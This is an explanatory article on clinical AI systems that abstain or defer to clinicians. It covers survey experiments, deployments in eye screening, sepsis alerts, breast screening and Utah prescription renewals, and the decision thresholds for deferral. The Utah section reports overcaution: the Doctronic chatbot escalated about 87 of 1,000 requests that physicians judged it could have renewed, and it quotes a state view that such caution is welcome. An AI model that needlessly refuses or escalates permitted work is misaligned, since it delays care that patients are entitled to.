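| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 72% | 51% | 66% |
| Physicians | 65% | 59% | 63% |

The first group lost more accuracy to wrong predictions and gained more from abstention. But when the system abstained, missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups (10 and 11 percentage points).

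Experience with AI may matter more than profession. Under abstention, missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. If experience explains the difference, training staff might help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. The researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance.

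Clinicians also rated the difficulty of each case on a scale from 1 to 4. For the cases with wrong predictions, the average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with abstention. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction among physicians and other practitioners.

### Three possible causes

Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term omission error for a failure to act because the software gave no prompt, and classes it as automation bias. The fall in false diagnoses fits this explanation, since a clinician who leans towards "no" will make fewer of them. The clinicians had all correctly identified what a deferral meant before they began, but they may not have applied this to every patient.

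A second possibility is that the visible predictions drew the clinicians' attention. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. The clinician may treat only the pneumonia, even if the patient has both. Psychologists call this availability bias.

A notice that the software has deferred may also lead clinicians to regard the case as hard and reason through it more cautiously instead of relying on a first impression. The higher difficulty ratings fit this idea. But the two groups took about the same time to complete the whole survey, with medians of 19 and 20 minutes, so any extra deliberation was probably brief.

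An experiment could separate these causes by varying what the model hides. If the model hid all three predictions for a patient, no visible prediction could distract clinicians from the other conditions, so extra missed diagnoses would point to one of the other two causes. Researchers could also ask clinicians to guess the hidden score. Guesses mostly below 50 would suggest that clinicians read a deferral as "no disease". A change in how clinicians think should show up in the time they spend on each case and in their spoken reasoning, and it should affect all three conditions, including those with a visible prediction.

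If clinicians misread an abstention as evidence against a diagnosis, a hospital could correct this with a clearer notice, such as "No estimate for heart failure. This is not evidence against it." If the problem is instead the predictions that clinicians still see, hiding all the predictions for that patient may be safer, although clinicians would then lose the correct ones too.

### How far the result applies

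Doctors may be more careful on a ward than in a survey, where a missed treatment harms nobody. On a ward, they can also examine the patient again or order another test, which the survey did not allow. Most participants worked in academic hospitals, and all 45 patients came from one institution.

The abstention was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones. Clinicians would lose part of the benefit of the correct predictions and follow some of the wrong ones. The experiment therefore gives a favourable estimate of diagnostic accuracy with abstention, but it isolates the effect of the notice well because poor choices about which predictions to hide can't explain the results.

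Even without AI, clinicians were also less accurate on the conditions the model got wrong (66%) than on those it got right (80%). Their average accuracy over all patients therefore overestimates how well they will do on cases where the system abstains, even if the abstention notice itself doesn't affect their accuracy.

### Should the notice include the prediction?

Bondi and colleagues had found a more favourable effect in a non-medical task. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many were hard to judge because the animals were far away or partly hidden. Each person saw 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, divided among four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right for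 exactly half.

With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The notice alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the photograph was difficult. Adding the prediction to the notice removed most of the gain, leaving accuracy at about 59%.

The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. When the model was right, most participants already agreed with it, so its prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway, and its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. This result, like the radiologists' results in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, is evidence against showing clinicians the estimate when a system abstains.

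The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem. The hospital model abstained on one condition while still giving scores for others. In the animal task, participants answered only one question about each photograph, so when the model abstained, they saw no other prediction that could distract them. The gain in that task was also measured in overall accuracy, which could conceal a change in the balance between missed animals and false sightings. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same survey, the notice helped both, but the other messages affected them differently.

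### Reasons, frequency and later advice

Later experiments have examined how members of the public, rather than clinicians, interpret the message itself. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 general questions with prepared answers, some true and some false. For most participants, the system declined to answer either two or four of the questions. It gave some of them a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

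When refusals were rare, average satisfaction with a refusal, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.23 without a reason and 1.91 with one. When refusals were frequent, giving a reason made little difference (1.24 without and 1.41 with). It did not matter which of the two reasons the system gave.

Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A developer who tunes a medical chatbot to satisfy its users could therefore teach it to guess. Refusals also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so occasional abstention may not show users that a system is careful. However, the participants had no stake in the answers, and a clinician might value a refusal more.

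An abstention can also affect whether people follow the next piece of advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other group was told in advance that the adviser would give advice only when it was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available". The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, where both groups received good advice.

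The effect depended on how people rated their own expertise. Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. People's accuracy on the task did not predict how they responded to abstention.

Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in trust more than it increased trust. After a poor first choice, self-rated experts who always received advice accepted the AI's correction 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose adviser sometimes abstained accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing every recommendation is tiring, and the experts did report less mental effort with abstention. But in the researchers' analysis, lower effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage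 points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance.

The comparison group may explain part of the difference. When the adviser abstained for one group, it told the other group to choose a different option, even if their first choice was equally good. Needless contradiction could make confident people less willing to take advice, although those who met more disagreement did not accept less advice later.

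If doctors respond as these self-rated experts did, abstention could make them more willing to accept a good recommendation later. The hospital experiment suggests that it also makes them miss more treatments in the current case. No experiment described here measured both effects in the same clinicians, or tested whether the wording of an abstention affects the diagnoses clinicians then make. The financial experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show how people respond after months of use.

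## What has happened where abstaining systems are used in care?

Some clinics have used abstaining systems for months or years, long enough to see what happens to patients when the system gives no answer. Much of what happens depends on the fallback, which is the person or procedure that takes over these cases.

| System | What it withholds | Who takes the case |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, eye screening in American primary care | Results from photographs that are too poor to read | Staff retake the photograph, and an eye specialist can examine patients who still have no result |
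| Google's eye screening in Thailand | Results from photographs that are too poor to read | At first a specialist at another clinic, later a specialist who reviews the photograph before any referral |
| COMPOSER, sepsis alerts in two Californian emergency departments | Predictions for unfamiliar patients or faulty data | The department's own staff |
| Breast screening software in Germany | A label on mammograms that are neither clearly normal nor highly suspicious | The radiologists, who read every mammogram anyway |
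| Doctronic, prescription renewals in Utah | Renewals for patients who have complications or need a laboratory test | A physician |

### Eye screening in American primary care

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it may lead to blindness if treated too late. IDx-DR is used to detect it in retinal photographs taken at a general practice. It was the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Its output is "detected", "not detected" or "insufficient image quality".

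The third output comes from a separate program that checks the photographs for focus, exposure, colour balance and the area of retina they cover. IDx-DR therefore abstains when a photograph is poor, but not when a good one is hard to interpret. The check takes seconds, so staff can retake the photographs while the patient is still there. If they still can't get good ones, the software recommends drops to widen the pupil.

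In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated it after four hours of training. About 65% of participants completed the set of four photographs at the first attempt. The others needed up to five retries, and 24% of all participants needed drops to dilate their pupils. Of the 852 participants with a reference diagnosis, 33 (4%) had no result. With only one attempt each, about 35% would have had no result.

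Ten of those 33 people had more than mild retinopathy, a slightly higher share (30%) than among the people who got a result (24%). The trial's headline sensitivity of 87% excludes these ten. Of all 208 people with the disease, the software detected 173, missed 25 and gave no result for ten. A practice that refers everyone without a result would get 183 of the 208 (88%) to a specialist, compared with 173 (83%) if it asked them to come back next year.

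People without a result may also have other eye problems. Abràmoff and colleagues compared the 819 participants they could analyse with 73 they could not: the 33 without a result and another 40 without a reference diagnosis. Among the 73, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the 819. Many of these people would benefit from seeing an eye specialist whatever the state of their retina.

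Rates in ordinary clinics can be higher. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 11.6% of images from 3,520 patients at ten primary care centres did not allow a diagnosis.

A very low abstention rate can also be a bad sign. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, software at an Indian health centre gave a result for all but four of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 unreadable, 21 of them in patients with cataracts, so the software gave results for 46 eyes that the graders could not read. This avoided some referrals, but some patients were probably reassured even though nobody could see their retina properly.

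Scotland's eye screening programme, which did not rely on AI in this period, gives an idea of how many people with unreadable photographs have retinopathy. The programme offers these people a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people who had unreadable photographs at their first screening and no recorded slit-lamp result. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% again had unreadable photographs. A programme that ignores people with unreadable photographs will therefore miss some disease.

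Research on AI screening often leaves out unreadable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, found that patients were more likely to attend a specialist appointment after AI screening. But the studies it covers lack data on unreadable images, so they don't show how many patients with such images dropped out. The review also cites a survey of AI screening in poorer countries, in which about 31 studies excluded these images from their results.

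### Google's clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google brought its retinopathy software to clinics there. Until then, nurses had photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of these clinics. They describe a tension between the image quality the software required and what clinics with few resources could achieve. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in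 poor light.

Staff told patients whose images the software rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time trying to retake or edit it. Under the old system, a specialist would have reviewed the photograph, which was slow but did not require the patient to travel.

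Google then changed the procedure. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how eye specialists began to review unreadable images together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The evidence of harm is also qualitative. It shows that patients lost time and were inconvenienced when their images were rejected, but not how many missed the appointment or lost sight as a result.

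A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It had a much stronger fallback, because a regional retina specialist read every image as a safety measure. The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, with almost the same specificity. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but this is not an abstention rate because it includes referrals for suspected disease and poor eyesight as well as unreadable images. The study is good evidence that the software reads images well, but it can't show how patients would fare without the specialists.

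### Sepsis alerts that can be indeterminate

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego. COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction to check whether a case is unfamiliar, which may happen because data are wrong or missing, or because the patient population has changed since training. It marks unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. This is meant to reduce false alarms, a serious problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Shashikumar and colleagues developed and tested COMPOSER on records from 515,720 patients in two American health systems.

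An indeterminate result does the patient little harm, because they are already in an emergency department, where staff can assess them as they would have without the software. The remaining danger is that staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 adults with sepsis at two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023, comparing the periods before and after nurses began to receive COMPOSER's alerts. The alerts were associated with a 17% relative decrease in deaths, a figure repeated in *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*.

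This is one of the few results for an abstaining system that concern deaths rather than accuracy. But a before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the software from other changes. Covid-19 came in waves during those 28 months, and staffing and treatment may have changed too. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers can measure.

Counting deaths only among patients diagnosed with sepsis creates another problem, because alerts can change who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 110 of 1,000 diagnosed patients die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose 200 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 11% to 9.2% (110 in 1,200). That is a 17% relative decrease, although the same number die. The example is extreme, and earlier treatment may well explain much of the real decrease. Researchers could reduce the problem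 by calculating COMPOSER's scores for patients from before the alerts began and comparing them with later patients who had similar scores.

Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study would not show that abstention contributed. All the patients in the later period had the same version of the software, so there was no group in which COMPOSER had to make a prediction for every case.

### Breast screening

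In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The software in the PRAIM study (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025) labels a mammogram as normal or highly suspicious only when its confidence is high. The rest get no label and the radiologists read them as usual, so abstention takes no more staff time than ordinary screening.

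PRAIM covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had their mammograms read with the software's support.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled for more tests per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Radiologists with AI support found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. However, the 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software. If they used it more often for certain women, or when they had more time, part of the difference could come from those choices. The large number of women makes a chance result unlikely but does not remove this bias.

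A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean fewer deaths, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. The overall result also does not show which part of the software helped. Radiologists could have found the additional cancers because of the flags, or because they had more attention left for unlabelled mammograms.

In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) tested software as an additional reader of mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the normal way, and the software could only flag a case for another human review. Since the result of the ordinary reading was known for every woman, the researchers could attribute any additional cancer to the extra step. They found such cancers in a single-centre pilot, a larger pilot and the full rollout. This design can't save radiologists any work or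 show what would happen if software replaced one of them.

Thresholds for these labels may not transfer from old images to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography software in the British National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software detected more cancers than the first human reader. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A silent trial can't show a benefit to patients, but this one revealed the threshold problem before anyone relied on the software.

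Some chest X-ray software goes further than PRAIM's and reports X-rays without a radiologist when its confidence that they are normal is high enough. A radiologist reads only the X-rays it does not clear, so the hospital has to re-read a sample of the cleared ones to find errors. To show with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 cleared X-rays is abnormal, a hospital would have to re-read 2,995 of them without finding an abnormality.

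### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to test a chatbot that renews prescriptions. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. When it does not recommend a renewal, for example because the patient has complications or needs a new laboratory test, it passes the request to a physician.

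Doctronic had already compared its system with doctors, but on urgent care rather than renewals. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Its diagnosis matched the clinician's in only four out of five cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Agreement on urgent care is weak evidence that the chatbot will identify a renewal it should not approve.

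Results from the first five months are more relevant. In this first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal. The table converts the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Chatbot's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, because the physician wanted more information |
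| Escalated to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, because the escalation was overly cautious |

If the reviewing physicians were right, the chatbot abstained unnecessarily on 12% of the requests it could have renewed (87 of 742) and recommended renewal for 25% of the requests that needed more information or a physician's decision (65 of 258). The 25% figure is less reassuring than the physicians' 91% agreement with the chatbot's recommended renewals, which is high partly because most requests are straightforward.

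A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually sided with the chatbot. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither accepted. This procedure could only lower the count of errors, because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved. A second physician might have questioned some of those.

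The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The reviewers judged cases on information that the chatbot had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention a symptom and the chatbot did not ask about it, the reviewer might not have noticed either. The state has started an independent review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations, but could also lead the system to approve more renewals that a physician would have questioned.

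According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state knew of no serious safety incidents after about three months. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because a physician checked every request before a patient received the drug, the safety record so far reflects the work of both the chatbot and the physicians.

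*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the chatbot's output for the first 250 patients. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. If, for every 1,000 requests, the chatbot still recommended 22 renewals that two physicians would question, a 10% check would pick up about two of them.

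The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April called for an immediate suspension. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the patient, looks for side effects and checks that the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians review every request in the first phase. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the later ones, when safety will depend largely on whether the chatbot escalates the right patients.

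A second Utah programme, run by the company Legion Health, uses fixed rules to decide when to pass a patient to a clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy as reasons to do so at once. Patients can also ask for a human review. The rules don't depend on the chatbot's confidence being well calibrated, but the chatbot still has to recognise the warning signs, and the rules don't cover dangers missing from the list.

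In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's software to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state also brought in outside evaluators for its new health care programmes (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Their judgement could be stronger evidence than agreement among a company's own physicians.

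### How much depends on the fallback?

The Thai clinics come closest to testing this, because Google changed what happened to patients with rejected images while screening continued. Abstention was a burden when patients had to travel to another clinic, and less of one when a specialist looked at the image first. In the American trial, the emergency departments, German breast screening and the first phase in Utah, someone was already available to take the case, and none of the studies reports a similar burden.

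This pattern supports but does not prove the idea that abstention works when there are staff to take the withheld cases and leaves patients worse off when there are not. The places with a good fallback also had more staff and money than the Thai clinics. Apart from the American eye trial, which checked how many of the 33 people without a result had the disease, these studies give little information about the patients whose cases the software withheld. A staffed fallback can also fail less visibly. In the experiment with 259 hospital clinicians, missed treatments rose even though a clinician took every withheld case.

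The fallback also has to be large enough. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its 4.5 million people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people. The software rejected about 20% of images. If the same share of people had no result, 540,000 a year would need a specialist. That is 2,700 for each of the country's 200 retinal specialists, or more than ten every working day. At the American trial's rate of 4%, each specialist would see 540 a year. Better lighting, more time for each photograph and a chance to retake it could therefore help these patients more than making the software more accurate on the images it accepts.

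## When is a refusal worth more than a higher accuracy figure?

When a system withholds an answer, a clinician has to decide instead, which takes time, and the clinician can also be wrong. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how likely the system and the clinician each are to be right about that case, and on how much delay and extra work the handover causes.

### The deferral rule

Let each wrong decision cost 1 and each right decision cost 0. If a system has a probability p of being right about a case, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. If it defers to a clinician who is right about such cases with probability h, the expected cost of error is 1 − h. The delay and the extra work add a cost d, measured as a fraction of an error. The system should defer when answering would cost more:

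1 − p > 1 − h + d

This simplifies to

p < h − d

Suppose clinicians get 80% of the deferred cases right and each deferral does a twentieth as much harm as an error. The system should then answer when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. It should give an answer with a 76% chance, even though that may seem too uncertain for medicine, because deferring would make the patient wait for a gain of only four percentage points.

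The deferral rule is a version of the rule in Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which rejects a case when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold. If the loss from a rejection is c, the threshold is 1 − c, and setting c to 1 − h + d gives the deferral rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for a yes-or-no question. With c = 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The decision is therefore the same at 88% as at 96%.

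Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold. Suppose 10% of cases have a confidence of about 75%. About a quarter of those answers will be wrong, so answering them adds about 2.5 errors per 100 cases. A hospital could add up the errors from such groups to predict the error rate at any threshold without knowing any outcomes.

All this requires correct probabilities, which are impossible to obtain in practice according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If an overconfident system states 80% confidence in 100 cases but gets only 65 right, a threshold of 75% lets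 all 100 answers through, with 35 errors. That threshold implies that four deferrals are as bad as one error, so deferring all 100 cases would have been equivalent to 25 errors.

### Thresholds for testing and treating

Doctors face a similar choice when they consider ordering a test. They can treat a patient now, leave the patient untreated, or find out more first. Without a further test, they should treat if the probability of disease is above

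t = H ÷ (H + B)

Here H is the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, and B is the benefit of treating one who does. If the benefit is four times the harm, t is 20%.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds two thresholds for cases where a test is available. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

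*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to calculate the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold from the treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios, the factors by which each result multiplies the odds of disease. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. A treatment threshold of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the testing threshold is at odds of 1 to 36, or 2.7%, and the test-treatment threshold is at odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. Any risk or cost of the test narrows the range between them.

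Deferral works like a test whose result is the clinician's opinion. Suppose a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, so that t is 50%, and clinicians correctly classify 80% of patients with the disease and 80% of those without it, regardless of the system's risk estimate. If deferral has no drawbacks of its own, the two thresholds are 20% and 80%, the same as Chow's.

If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds for the probability of disease fall to 6% and 50%. The system should then answer "no disease" only when it is at least 94% sure, but can answer "disease" when it is 50% sure. A hospital that uses the same confidence cut-off for both answers will defer the wrong patients.

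### The break-even point for Systems A and B

System A, the more accurate of the two invented systems, answers all 1,000 cases and makes 80 errors. System B makes 34 errors in its 850 answers and passes the other 150 cases to clinicians, so the total harm with B is

34 + 150 × (1 − h + d)

The table gives this total for several values of h and d. B is better wherever the figure is below 80.

| Clinicians' accuracy on the withheld cases (h) | Deferral costs nothing | Deferral costs 0.05 of an error | Deferral costs 0.10 of an error |
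|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 56.5 | 64 |
| 80% | 64 | 71.5 | 79 |
| 70% | 79 | 86.5 | 94 |
| 60% | 94 | 101.5 | 109 |

If deferral itself has no downside, B is better only when clinicians are right more than about 69% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, B is better only when an error is more than about nine times as bad as a deferral.

A break-even figure is useful because nobody knows precisely how much worse an error is than a referral. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that there is no consensus on how to determine even the ordinary treatment threshold, despite several attempts. To choose between A and B, a hospital only has to decide whether it would accept nine more referrals to prevent one error.

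The clinicians' accuracy has to be measured on the withheld cases. If they did as well on these as the 259 hospital clinicians did without AI (66% where the model was wrong and 80% where it was right), they would get about 108 of the 150 right, or 72%. The total would be 76 errors, and counting each deferral as 0.03 of an error would cancel B's advantage. B could also lose its advantage if clinicians behave differently after an abstention.

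B can be right to defer its doubtful cases even when the hospital should choose A. B would get only 43% of the 150 withheld cases right if it had to answer them, so it should defer them whenever h − d is above 43%. If clinicians get 60% of them right and d is zero, B should defer them, but the hospital should still buy A.

The same clinicians could not improve A's results, because A's confidence is the same in every case. If they handled 150 randomly chosen cases in place of A and got 80% right, they would make 30 errors, while A would have made 12.

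### When some errors are worse than others

If every error in a certain kind of case is s times as bad, whether the system or a clinician makes it, the deferral rule becomes

p < h − d ÷ s

With h at 80% and d at 0.10, the threshold is 70% for an ordinary case and 79% for one in which an error is ten times as bad. More serious consequences justify more deferral, but the threshold never rises above h, however serious the error, because handing the case to someone less likely to be right does not help.

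Even within the same kind of case, a missed disease and a false alarm can also differ in severity, and this can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the errors with A and B divide into missed diseases and false alarms as follows, where B's errors include those made by clinicians on the cases it withholds.

| | System A | System B with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diseases | 10 | 24 |
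| False alarms | 70 | 40 |
| All errors | 80 | 64 |
| Harm if a missed disease is as bad as nine false alarms | 160 | 256 |

B makes fewer errors but does more harm. It would do less harm only if a missed disease were less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible for rare diseases, because nearly all of a model's confident answers about them are "no".

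### Net benefit

Net benefit is a standard way to include unequal harms when comparing risk scores. It uses the decision threshold t, the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

A true positive here is a patient with the disease whom the score selects for treatment, and a false positive is a selected patient without it. The risk threshold for treatment determines how much a false positive counts against a true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each unnecessary biopsy counts as a quarter of a cancer found (the odds at 20% risk, or 20 to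 80). Benchmark penalties for wrong answers also use the odds at the threshold.

A score is worth using only if it beats the simple policies of treating everyone and treating no one. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour score, at a threshold of 10%, the calculation is

414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.443

Extensive surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.428, and surgery for none would have a net benefit of 0. ADNEX improves on surgery for all by a small margin, 0.015. It spares 296 women with benign tumours an extensive operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the missed cancers offset 180 of the operations avoided, leaving a gain equivalent to 116 avoided operations. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’*, a letter about a model for surgical patients, recommends a similar conversion into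 counts because clinicians find them more intuitive. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX did better than both surgery for all and surgery for none at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

Researchers can also calculate net benefit for a system that abstains, if they count the final decisions, including the clinicians', and subtract a penalty for the deferrals. At a threshold of 10%, A's advantage over B in the last table is equivalent to finding about 11 more cases of disease per 1,000 patients, with no increase in false alarms.

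### How miscalibration changes who gets treated

Miscalibration puts patients on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, which can make using a score worse than treating everyone or no one. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%. This threshold implies that treating a healthy patient does a quarter as much harm as treating an ill patient does good. If a score assigns 100 patients a 30% risk but only 12 are ill, doctors who follow it treat 12 ill patients and 88 healthy ones. The net benefit is 12 − 88/4 = −10, so treating none of them would have been better. If the score instead assigns 100 patients a 10% risk but 30 are ill, doctors treat none of them and miss a net benefit of 30 − 70/4 = 12.5.

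Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, proves that two simple checks are enough to find such failures. A score beats treating no one if the proportion of selected patients who are ill is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone if the proportion of unselected patients who are ill is below the threshold. ADNEX passes both checks at 10%, since 72% of the women it flagged had a malignant tumour, compared with 6% of the others. In a small sample, a score can also fail a check by chance.

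*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* points out that calibration errors do the most damage near the decision threshold. Miscalibration can reduce a score's benefit even when the score still beats treating everyone and treating no one, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* counts that loss as clinically harmful too. Recalibrating ADNEX lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points but slightly raised its net benefit at the 10% threshold, from 0.443 to 0.444. A hospital that chose by accuracy would have kept the version with the lower net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues explain that accuracy reliably favours correct probabilities only at a threshold of 50%, where a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad. Few medical decisions have a threshold near 50%.

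### Is the most accurate AI the best teammate?

If clinicians make the decision themselves whenever a system is unsure, the system's accuracy in those cases doesn't matter. A developer could therefore accept more errors in those cases to make the system more accurate where clinicians rely on it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea by training models to maximise the performance of the person and the model together.

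In their set-up, a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. The person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the task alone, which costs λ points of effort. A person who is right with probability a should accept the recommendation when the model's confidence is at least

a − λ ÷ (1 + β)

This is the deferral rule in different symbols, with a for the person's accuracy instead of h, and λ ÷ (1 + β) instead of d, because a wrong decision scores 1 + β points less than a right one. In the main tests, the person was always right, half a point was deducted for each task the person solved, and an error lost one point, so the threshold was 75%.

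Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, about credit, criminal reoffending and deaths in hospital. They compared ordinary training with training for the expected score of the human-AI team. On the hospital data, team training lowered the simpler model's accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% and raised the team's expected score from 0.694 to 0.760, but the average score from actual decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. With team training, the score from actual decisions fell in all eight tests on real data and rose only on artificial data.

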